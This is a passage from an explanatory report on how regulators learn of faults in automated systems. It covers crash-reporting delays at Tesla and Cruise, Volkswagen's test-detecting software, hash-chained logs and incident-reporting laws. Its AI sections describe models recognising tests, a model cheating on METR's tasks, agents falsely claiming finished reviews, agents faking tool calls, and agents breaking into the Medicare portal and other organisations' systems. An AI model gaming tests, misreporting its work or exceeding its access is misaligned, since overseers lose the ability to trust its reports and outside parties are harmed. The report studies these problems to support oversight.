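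NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) asked Tesla for the date it first received notice of each crash. For some reports, Tesla had given the source of its knowledge as "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what employees had done to find those crashes and when the first of them knew. Tesla's lateness in reporting is well documented, but the explanation for it comes from Tesla itself. NHTSA also asked for a chronology of system outages, which would help to test that explanation. The agency had also received allegations that some crashes in customers' claims had never been reported.

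Late reports can delay the search for a systematic fault. One of the 123 reports concerns a crash that NHTSA is also examining in a separate investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software fails to detect when glare or airborne material such as dust impairs its cameras, and so warns the driver too late or not at all.

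NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. NHTSA does not say when Tesla learned of the crash, so it is unclear how much of the delay came before Tesla knew about it and how much came after. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

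Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in which the software was engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting, in which case the true number could be higher than nine.

The public sees even less than regulators do. According to Electrek, Tesla redacts the descriptions of its Austin robotaxi crashes as confidential, so outsiders can count the crashes but cannot tell whether several had the same cause.

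### The crash data that Tesla said it did not have

In a Florida lawsuit, Tesla said for more than a year that it did not have data that was on its own servers. The case arose from a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for his phone. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

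After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Engineers can use the file to make a video of what the car detected and was about to do. In *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes how the plaintiffs tried to get this file, asking Tesla from May 2023 onwards for crash data. Tesla produced footage from the front camera and some logs, but said it could find no snapshot under the ID numbers of the car's computer or the trip. It concluded that the car had never sent one.

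In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. That autumn their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with proof that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the key data within minutes on a copy of the computer's contents. Tesla then admitted that it had held the snapshot all along.

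The plaintiffs alleged that someone at Tesla had intentionally tried to delete the file from its servers, that the company had persuaded a police investigator not to ask for it, and that it later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. An engineer and manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the servers. A service technician stated that he had not switched on the Autopilot computer when the police brought it in, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that contradicted it.

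The case established that Tesla had the data and wrongly said it did not. Tesla called this a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that it was intentional, but ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving the data.

Tesla's lawyer argued that the company had no reason to hide the data, because they helped its defence by showing that an attentive driver could have reacted. In the reconstructed video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before reaching them at 62 mph. The plaintiffs used the same video to argue that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Since the data supported either side's argument, they are weak evidence of Tesla's motive.

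In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million. Tesla later argued that the evidence about the missing data was irrelevant and had prejudiced the jury, according to Fortune (2025). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

The plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the computers for five years. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data after a similar crash today, so families in later cases may have to rely on Tesla's copy.

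### The OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Cruise and Tesla failed to report what their own vehicles had done on the road, whereas the OpenAI case involved a public service that OpenAI did not run. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to SBS News and The Straits Times, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public that month, and OpenAI was contrite when it appeared before an Australian inquiry.

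The government therefore heard of the intrusion 84 days after it happened. Depending on which day in August OpenAI discovered it, discovery took between 44 and 74 days and reporting took another 10 to 40. Most of the delay was late discovery. The rest looks like slow escalation, though OpenAI may have spent some of it confirming which agent was responsible and what it had opened. A company can send a short first warning before finishing that work, and the agency that runs the portal could then start checking its own access records.

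Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency. The break-ins happened in testing, not in a deployed service.

### Comparing the delays

| Case | Event | Discovery by the company | Notice to authorities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
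| Cruise, dragging of a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | 3 October 2023 | NHTSA: video on 3 October, crash report describing the dragging on 2 November; DMV: copy of the video on 13 October | 6 October 2023, by Forbes |
| Tesla, fatal crash under investigation for poor visibility | 28 November 2023 | | 27 June 2024 | |
| Tesla, Key Largo crash data | 25 April 2019 | Autumn 2024, after the plaintiffs' experts recovered the file | | |
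| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Anthropic, break-ins during tests | From April 2026 | | | 30 July 2026 |

Cruise was by far the quickest to notify regulators after the event, briefing them the next morning. NHTSA had the full video that afternoon. But Cruise is also the only company in the table that has admitted to giving a regulator a false record with intent to influence an investigation. A deadline for the first report would not have prevented this, because Cruise's report was prompt but incomplete.

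The date of discovery is missing for Tesla's fatal crash. To avoid such gaps, an overseer could ask for three dates with every report: when the data reached the company, when an employee first understood them, and when that employee told the people responsible for reporting. The company would still supply the dates, but message records like those from Cruise's chat channel could later show that they were wrong.

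## When the system writes the record of its own behaviour

Even a company that immediately discloses everything it has can disclose only what its system recorded. The system shapes that record in four ways. It records only what it detected, and it sorts events into categories that determine what the operator stores and who is told. It may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Increasingly, AI systems also write the summaries that people read instead of the event log. Blind spots, wrong labels and responses to test conditions can all mislead an overseer without the system intending it.

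### Blind spots and wrong labels

Suppose each shuttle in the invented city logs a near miss whenever it detects a pedestrian less than a metre away. The shuttles come that close to pedestrians 100 times a month and the software detects 90% of these encounters, so the log contains 90 near misses. An update then lowers the detection rate to 60%. Because the shuttles don't brake for people they fail to detect, close encounters rise to 120 a month, but the log contains only 72. An overseer who relied on the log would conclude that near misses had fallen by a fifth, when they had risen by a fifth.

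When a system writes its own log, the fault that endangers a pedestrian also removes the evidence of the danger. The log is therefore least complete where the system is weakest, and reading it more carefully doesn't recover the missing evidence.

Operators cannot keep or review everything, so the system's own label often determines whether a car saves a full recording and alerts someone. A shuttle that classifies a collision with a bicycle as a pothole may save only one line of text. The label can also determine what the system does next, as when Cruise's car misclassified a frontal collision and drove on. Someone can reclassify the event later only if the raw sensor data survive.

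Decision programs have the same weakness, since a label such as "income too high" says nothing about a doubled wage.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

Volkswagen's emissions software is the clearest case of a deployed system that behaved differently when tested. It was not AI and did not run a public service, and people designed it to behave that way.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars as they drove on Californian highways, city streets and mountain roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned the work after finding high emissions from cars in Europe. Its director told *Scientific American* that his team suspected Europe's official tests were laxer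 than America's.

Two of the cars also went through the official American test cycle in a California Air Resources Board laboratory. The table compares their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, with the legal limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre. The study identified the cars only by letter, so their names come from Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

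| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 50% below the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 64% below the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | Around or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

By these figures, the Jetta emitted between 30 and 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Cold engines could not explain the gap, because the laboratory test included a cold start and the road trips began with warm engines. The portable equipment could not explain it either, because its readings agreed with the laboratory's to within about 20% when both measured the Passat.

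Before the road tests, the researchers had also scanned all three cars' diagnostic systems for fault codes and found none. The engine computers had no malfunction to record, since they were doing what their designers intended.

The Passat did much worse than the BMW, although the two cars used similar exhaust treatment. Thompson and colleagues suggested ordinary engineering reasons for the difference, such as a catalyst that was too small or a setting that saved on the treatment fluid. They accused nobody and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Their measurements established a discrepancy, but finding the reason for it required someone with the power to question the manufacturer.

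The ICCT told Scientific American that the inconsistency in the results was a major factor in its decision to contact the regulators, the California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015, sixteen months after the study, Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second calibration for use only during certification tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software detected when a car was being tested and turned on the full emissions controls only then.

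Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, put the number of cars with this software at nearly half a million. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists model years 2009 to 2015, so these cars had been passing official tests for years. More tests of the same kind would have given the same result. A measurement taken during ordinary driving exposed the software, and an overseer of a decision program can do something similar by sampling real cases instead of submitting test cases.

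### Whether AI models can recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write a rule for detecting a test, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use during training without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Several measurements suggest that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has grown. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) that training increased evaluation awareness in their experiments. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) cite a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured by how often the model's written reasoning mentioned a test. They regard such counts as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without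 mentioning it.

Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models.

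The ratings depended partly on which model had written the transcript. This accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts, and every judge rated text by one of Anthropic's models as the most like real use. Li and colleagues corrected for this. More importantly, they measured only whether a model can spot a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result.

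According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model behaved as its developer intended, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

The evidence that awareness changes behaviour is harder to interpret. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, put harmful requests to 35 open models, which anyone can download and run. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that said a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% of those that said the situation was real. Better behaviour under observation could explain the drop when a grader was mentioned, but not the larger drop when the situation was described as real. The models may have become more cautious whenever the wording signalled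 that the answer mattered.

### A test result that depended on how the testers counted cheating

A model can also invalidate a test by exploiting its flaws. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

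METR detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited. Counting those attempts as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no results. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

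METR's usual practice also depends on detecting the cheating. Any cheating that METR missed would have counted as a success and raised the estimate. An agency that chooses software by a single test score would want to know how many results the testers threw out and why.

METR was reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse tendencies. It would worry more about a future model that appeared much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A confidentiality agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but it advises readers not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

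### Agents that report work they did not do

An agent usually ends a long task by writing a report, and the person who assigned the task may read nothing else. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how far such reports can be trusted. They gave agents built on 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of billing software or a check of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report what they had covered. Every file was short enough for the model to read, and the instructions did not encourage lying.

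The researchers compared each report with a record of the files that the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if even one distinctive line of it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the report stated that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Only about one in five of these reports disclosed it. Across all runs, 55% of the reports were misleading about what the agent had read.

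Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but anyone reading their reports would have known to look again. Requiring an agent to divide the work among helper agents led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the agent was no more likely to say so in its report.

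The rates would probably be lower for easier jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by testing them on one of Anthropic's models. An AI model judged whether each report was misleading, but the count of opened files did not depend on that judgement.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which software developers used coding agents for real work. Developers corrected the agent or objected to what it had done 16,118 times, and 23% of these cases involved an agent misreporting its own work. Problems of all kinds became less frequent over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

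Tang and colleagues could count only what developers noticed and complained about. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew reports at random from real sessions and checked each against the record of what the agent had done. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In one session from the same collection, an agent said its change would create some missing database tables. It had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every instruction it received, and the user found out only when the same errors came back.

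None of these studies shows that an agent meant to deceive anyone. Smyth and colleagues defined false claims so that they could identify them without guessing at motives. One explanation they offer is that training rewards reports that look successful. If so, an agent can learn to write such reports without planning to mislead. The motive makes little practical difference to an overseer who receives a false report, but it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to train the behaviour out of the model.

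### The sceptical reading

Some apparent evaluation awareness is a reaction to the format of the questions. Nayan and colleagues first ran the usual kind of test on 37 open models, and 24 could tell tests from real use better than chance, with a best score of 0.714. They then used prompts in which some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well, mostly by recognising the layout, dropped to the level of guessing.

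The models in that experiment were much smaller than the ones Li and colleagues tested, so the result may not hold for the most capable systems. A model that reacts only to layout can also still make a test unreliable, just as Volkswagen's software did without understanding pollution law. But the finding weakens the claim that models know they are being watched, and it suggests that test designers could improve their tests by making test cases look like ordinary ones.

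In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object more broadly to research on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue aims of their own. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers credited the animals with human traits, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. Their criticism applies to striking stories about a single model's behaviour, but less to counts of unread files, which require no assumption about what the agent wanted.

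None of these studies examined a deployed public service. The coding sessions were real work, but the users were software developers who could try out the result, and the other findings come from laboratory tests. The studies are a reason to check an agent's reports in a benefits office, but they can't be used to estimate how often those reports would be wrong. The problems seen in deployed public services have been simpler, such as the Cruise car's wrong label for its collision.

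### A recorder that the system cannot write to

Smyth and colleagues could catch the agent's false reports because their test software kept a separate record of the agent's actions. It stored the result of every tool call along with the call itself, which is a request by the agent to open a file or run a program.

A record of an AI agent's behaviour is trustworthy only if the agent cannot alter it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. This happened in a test, not in a public service, but it is a good reason not to let an agent keep its own log.

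In a benefits agency, the recorder could log the agent's requests as they reach the case files, using an account that the agent cannot use. In a car, it could store the camera images and wheel speeds before the driving software interprets them. An investigator could then recognise a collision that the software had misclassified. The recorder would help less with events the cameras missed, because it would have no images of them.

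It also does not stop the operator from deleting the recording. A copy held by someone else guards against that loss, as in the Key Largo case, where the plaintiffs recovered Tesla's crash data from computers that the police had kept. An overseer could also have the recorder send a copy to an independent custodian as soon as it makes a recording, before anybody knows whether the recording will prove embarrassing. The custodian need not be able to read the copy, because the operator could encrypt it and deposit the key with a court or regulator.

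### Making later edits visible

Sending full copies is expensive, and a cheaper method reveals whether anyone has changed a log without giving the overseer the log itself. It uses a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short value. In a hash-chained log, the value for each entry depends on the entry and on the value before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ \text{record}_i)$$

In a toy version, H starts at zero. For each new record, it multiplies the previous value by 31, adds the record and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The benefits agency's program logs $900, $2,800 and $1,100 as the monthly incomes it used to decide three cases. The second claimant earned $1,400, but the program doubled it.

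$$h_1 = 900, \qquad h_2 = (31 \times 900 + 2800) \bmod 997 = 790, \qquad h_3 = (31 \times 790 + 1100) \bmod 997 = 665$$

The agency sends the regulator the last value, 665. When the claimant complains, somebody at the agency changes the second entry to $1,400 or deletes it. The regulator later asks for the log and recalculates the chain.

| Log that the regulator receives | Last value | Matches 665? |
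|---|---|---|
| 900, 2,800, 1,100 | 665 | Yes |
| 900, 1,400, 1,100 (second entry edited) | 136 | No |
| 900, 1,100 (second entry deleted) | 87 | No |

The toy function is easy to cheat. Someone who changes the second entry to 1,400 can also change the third to 1,629, which brings the last value back to 665. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose values are 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second log that produces the same value.

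Most of the protection comes from sending the value to the regulator. If the agency kept all the values itself, it could edit an entry, recalculate everything after it and present a consistent chain. The agency can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last sent a value, so sending one every hour leaves less room for tampering than sending one every month. Hourly values also narrow the search after a mismatch, because a single final value shows that something changed but not which entry. A mismatch does not prove dishonesty, since a damaged disk would also cause one.

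The chain cannot guarantee that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If the program had decided the second case on $2,800 but logged $1,400, the agency would have lodged 136, and every later check would have succeeded. If the program had never logged the case, the agency would have lodged 87, and the checks would still have succeeded. A hash chain would therefore have done little about Horizon's false shortfalls, which were in the accounts from the start. It would have helped more with the transactions that Fujitsu's staff could insert remotely, but only if they were inserted among entries whose value was already lodged elsewhere.

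### Comparing the log with outside counts

To find entries the system never wrote, an overseer needs a list from another source. Suppose the agency's log contains 300 stopped payments for April. The bank that pays the claimants finds 500 people who received money in March but not in April, excluding those who left the scheme. At least 200 stopped payments are then missing from the log, and the overseer can ask about each one by name. Comparing individual cases is safer than comparing totals, because in a total, 20 duplicate entries would hide 20 missing ones.

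Outside lists usually have gaps too. The cameras on Austin's school buses, for example, recorded nothing on streets without a bus. But two incomplete lists can give an estimate of what both of them miss. Say that cameras outside the operator's control record 40 violations by a fleet, and the fleet's own logs contain 60, of which 30 also appear on the cameras. The logs therefore captured 30 of the 40 violations known from the cameras, or 75%. If they captured 75% of all violations, the total is

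$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 60}{30} = 80$$

The two lists together contain 70 different violations, so about ten appear on neither.

Biologists estimate fish populations this way: they mark some fish, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes that violations caught on camera are as likely as any others to appear in the log. Darkness or heavy rain could break that assumption by causing the cameras and the cars to miss the same violations. The lists would then overlap too much, and the estimate would be too low.

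Comparing lists can confirm that an entry exists, but not that it is correct. To find a wrong income figure, an overseer must still have cases decided again.

### What the records cost

A log detailed enough to explain a robotaxi's mistakes also contains the faces of passers-by and the journeys of passengers. A similar log from a benefits agency contains people's incomes and perhaps their illnesses. Each extra copy is another place the data can leak from. The operator can reduce the risk by removing data that investigators are unlikely to need, but nobody can be sure in advance what they will need.

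Hash chains also make it harder to erase data. If the agency deletes a claimant's record because the law requires it, the regulator can't recalculate the chain past that point. The usual solution is to chain a hash of each record instead of the record itself, so that the agency can delete the record and keep its hash. Someone could still work out a short record from its hash. A monthly income, for example, has only a few thousand plausible values, and anyone could hash them all to see which one matches. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and deleting the number along with the record.

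The chain takes very little space to store. At 32 bytes a value, 50,000 decisions a month produce 1.6 megabytes. Video takes far more. Using invented but modest figures, if 3,000 robotaxis each drove ten hours a day and recorded 10 gigabytes an hour, six months of recordings would fill about 55,000 terabytes.

Operators can avoid most of this expense by keeping full recordings only of events that the system marks as important. But then the record again depends on the system labelling events correctly. A sensible compromise is to keep a random sample as well. Saving one hour in 100 would take about 550 terabytes and give an overseer some recordings of ordinary driving to search for events that the system failed to mark.

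### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk must be technically able to log events automatically over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes of these logs. They must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring of the system after release, and allow operators, which the Act calls deployers, to monitor it in use.

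Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, have to record more. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* lists the period of each use, the database the system compared people against, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the staff who verified the result.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Operators must also keep logs for at least six months, according to Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*.

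The duties were postponed and are not yet in force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Article 12 does not require a recorder separate from the system, a copy held by a third party or protection against later edits. A provider could comply with a log that the system writes itself and the provider's staff can change. Six months is also a short time to keep logs compared with how long faults have taken to reach an overseer. Tesla reported one fatal crash after 212 days, and Australia's Ombudsman heard of the unlawful benefit cancellations only after more than two and a half years. The law also requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate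 to the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that a benefits agency has to keep them for at least as long as claimants can challenge a decision.

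## Rules that require incidents to be reported

An event log helps an overseer only if the overseer learns of the incident. Reporting laws require somebody to tell an overseer that something has gone wrong, usually within days. Most apply only after serious harm, so they don't cover many of the faults that bus cameras, courts and journalists eventually revealed.

### What a reporting rule has to settle

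Lawmakers who write a reporting rule have to decide who must report, which events they must report, when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts. They also have to decide what the report must contain, who may read it and what the penalty is for failing to report.

Claimants complain to the benefits agency, so the agency often learns of a fault before the company that built the program does. Article 73 of the EU AI Act nevertheless puts the main duty to report serious incidents on that company, the provider. Under Article 26, an agency that uses the program and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. It can do so only if its caseworkers recognise that a serious incident has occurred.

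The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Without that limit, a provider could delay its report indefinitely while it investigated the cause. But the limit doesn't address late discovery, because the 15 days start only when the provider becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI took at least 44 days to find out that its agent had opened files in Australia's Medicare portal, and under such a rule those days would not have counted towards the limit.

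The provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's draft reporting template with two others and found that it includes fields for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection but doesn't define them. The hypothetical benefits agency repaired its program in August but left 1,000 people unpaid, so it's unclear whether the incident ended with the repair or is still going on. The Commission's template focuses on users when recording who was harmed, but the people harmed may not be users. The users of a benefits program are arguably the caseworkers rather than the people who receive benefits, and a child crossing the road in front of a robotaxi isn't a user of the robotaxi.

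After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This matters for a fleet because an overnight repair can erase the faulty version from every copy.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. That authority notifies the Commission. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report separately to the EU's AI Office. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports or share them with the public.

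### Five laws compared

The other four laws in the table are American. The Standing General Order from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, covers crashes of automated vehicles. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) covers attacks on computer systems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, which SB 53 defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

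| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | From awareness: 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Each member state decides | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
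| Standing General Order | Manufacturers and operators that the order names, to NHTSA | A crash in which automated driving was on within the preceding 30 seconds | 5 days from notice for serious crashes; monthly for lesser ones | Up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million | June 2021; amended June 2025 |
| CIRCIA | Critical-infrastructure organisations, to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from a payment | Subpoena, then court action | The date that CISA sets in its final rule |
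| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in New York's financial regulator | A critical safety incident, as in California | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |

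Sidhu and colleagues reproduce the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53. If someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a developer loses control of a model, the event counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. SB 53 defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A report is also due if, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies this last clause as the only trigger in either SB 53 or the EU AI Act that clearly applies without confirmed harm.

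Europe's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure looks strict, but the disruption has to be both serious and irreversible. The Optus failure in Australia, which blocked emergency calls for about half a day, would probably not qualify, since the calls worked again afterwards. If someone had died as a result, the ten-day limit would apply. (Optus's firewall was not AI, so the Act would not have covered it anyway.)

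### When the European duty begins

In July 2026, the EU postponed the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III through an amending regulation known as the Omnibus. These sections contain the main rules for high-risk systems, including those on logging, and now apply from December 2027 to uses such as benefits decisions and from August 2028 to AI in certain products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus sets no new date for it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026.

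But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, Article 73 seems to cover no systems. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a court or the Commission could read them differently.

If a system was already in service before the new rules apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the Omnibus, if the first copy of a system was in service before the rules apply, later copies of the same design are treated the same way. A benefits agency that starts using a program in November 2027 could therefore run it in every office for more than two and a half years before its provider has to report anything. An update like the one that doubled wages might be too small to count as a significant change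 of design.

Guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission announced only a draft, on 26 September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the consultation ran until 7 November and that the Commission expected the final version to apply from August 2026. Sidhu and colleagues still described the Commission's templates as drafts in a paper for a summer 2026 conference.

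Some AI systems will remain outside Article 73 even then. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The duty on general-purpose models may fill part of this gap. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that future incidents like it may not be reportable.

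### A robotaxi that passes a school bus

None of the five laws requires a report when a robotaxi drives past a school bus with its stop arm out but hits nobody, as Waymo's cars did in Austin.

The Standing General Order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, and it also counts a car as involved if it contributes to someone else's impact. It therefore doesn't cover a car that drives past a bus without hitting anything or contributing to another impact. Article 73 doesn't cover road vehicles, because the Act lists EU vehicle-approval laws among the product laws to which only a few of its articles apply. Even without that exemption, the incident wouldn't qualify, because nobody was hurt. CIRCIA covers only attacks, and the two state laws cover only incidents that involve a frontier model and, in almost every case, a death or injury.

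An older American rule did apply, which requires a vehicle manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that its product has a safety defect. Waymo filed its school-bus recall under this rule, which applies even if nobody has been hurt. But the manufacturer largely controls when the five days begin, because they run from its own determination. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company did not file the recall until 10 December.

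If only crashes must be reported, an overseer has to wait for a fault to cause one before receiving a report. Suppose that one in 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus ends with a car hitting a child, and that ten cities each have Austin's rate of 1.5 illegal passes a week. The first crash report would then arrive, on average, after 67 school weeks, or nearly two school years, and about 1,000 illegal passes.

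A reporting trigger based on a system's behaviour, like the one in NHTSA's December letter to Waymo, would avoid the wait. If this had been a standing rule with a five-day deadline, and Waymo's monitoring had detected the first event on the day it happened, NHTSA would have known by 27 September. It opened its investigation on 17 October, after a television report. The settlement that required Cruise to report its cars' traffic violations shows that such a rule can work, though it applied to only one company and came as a sanction.

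*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* proposes three conditions that together justify escalating an incident before it causes any harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences. The school-bus fault would probably fail the second condition, since most passes hurt nobody. The proposal concerns incidents serious enough for governments to warn one another, so a city's or a country's own rule for its robotaxis needs a much lower threshold.

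### Two hundred wrong decisions a month

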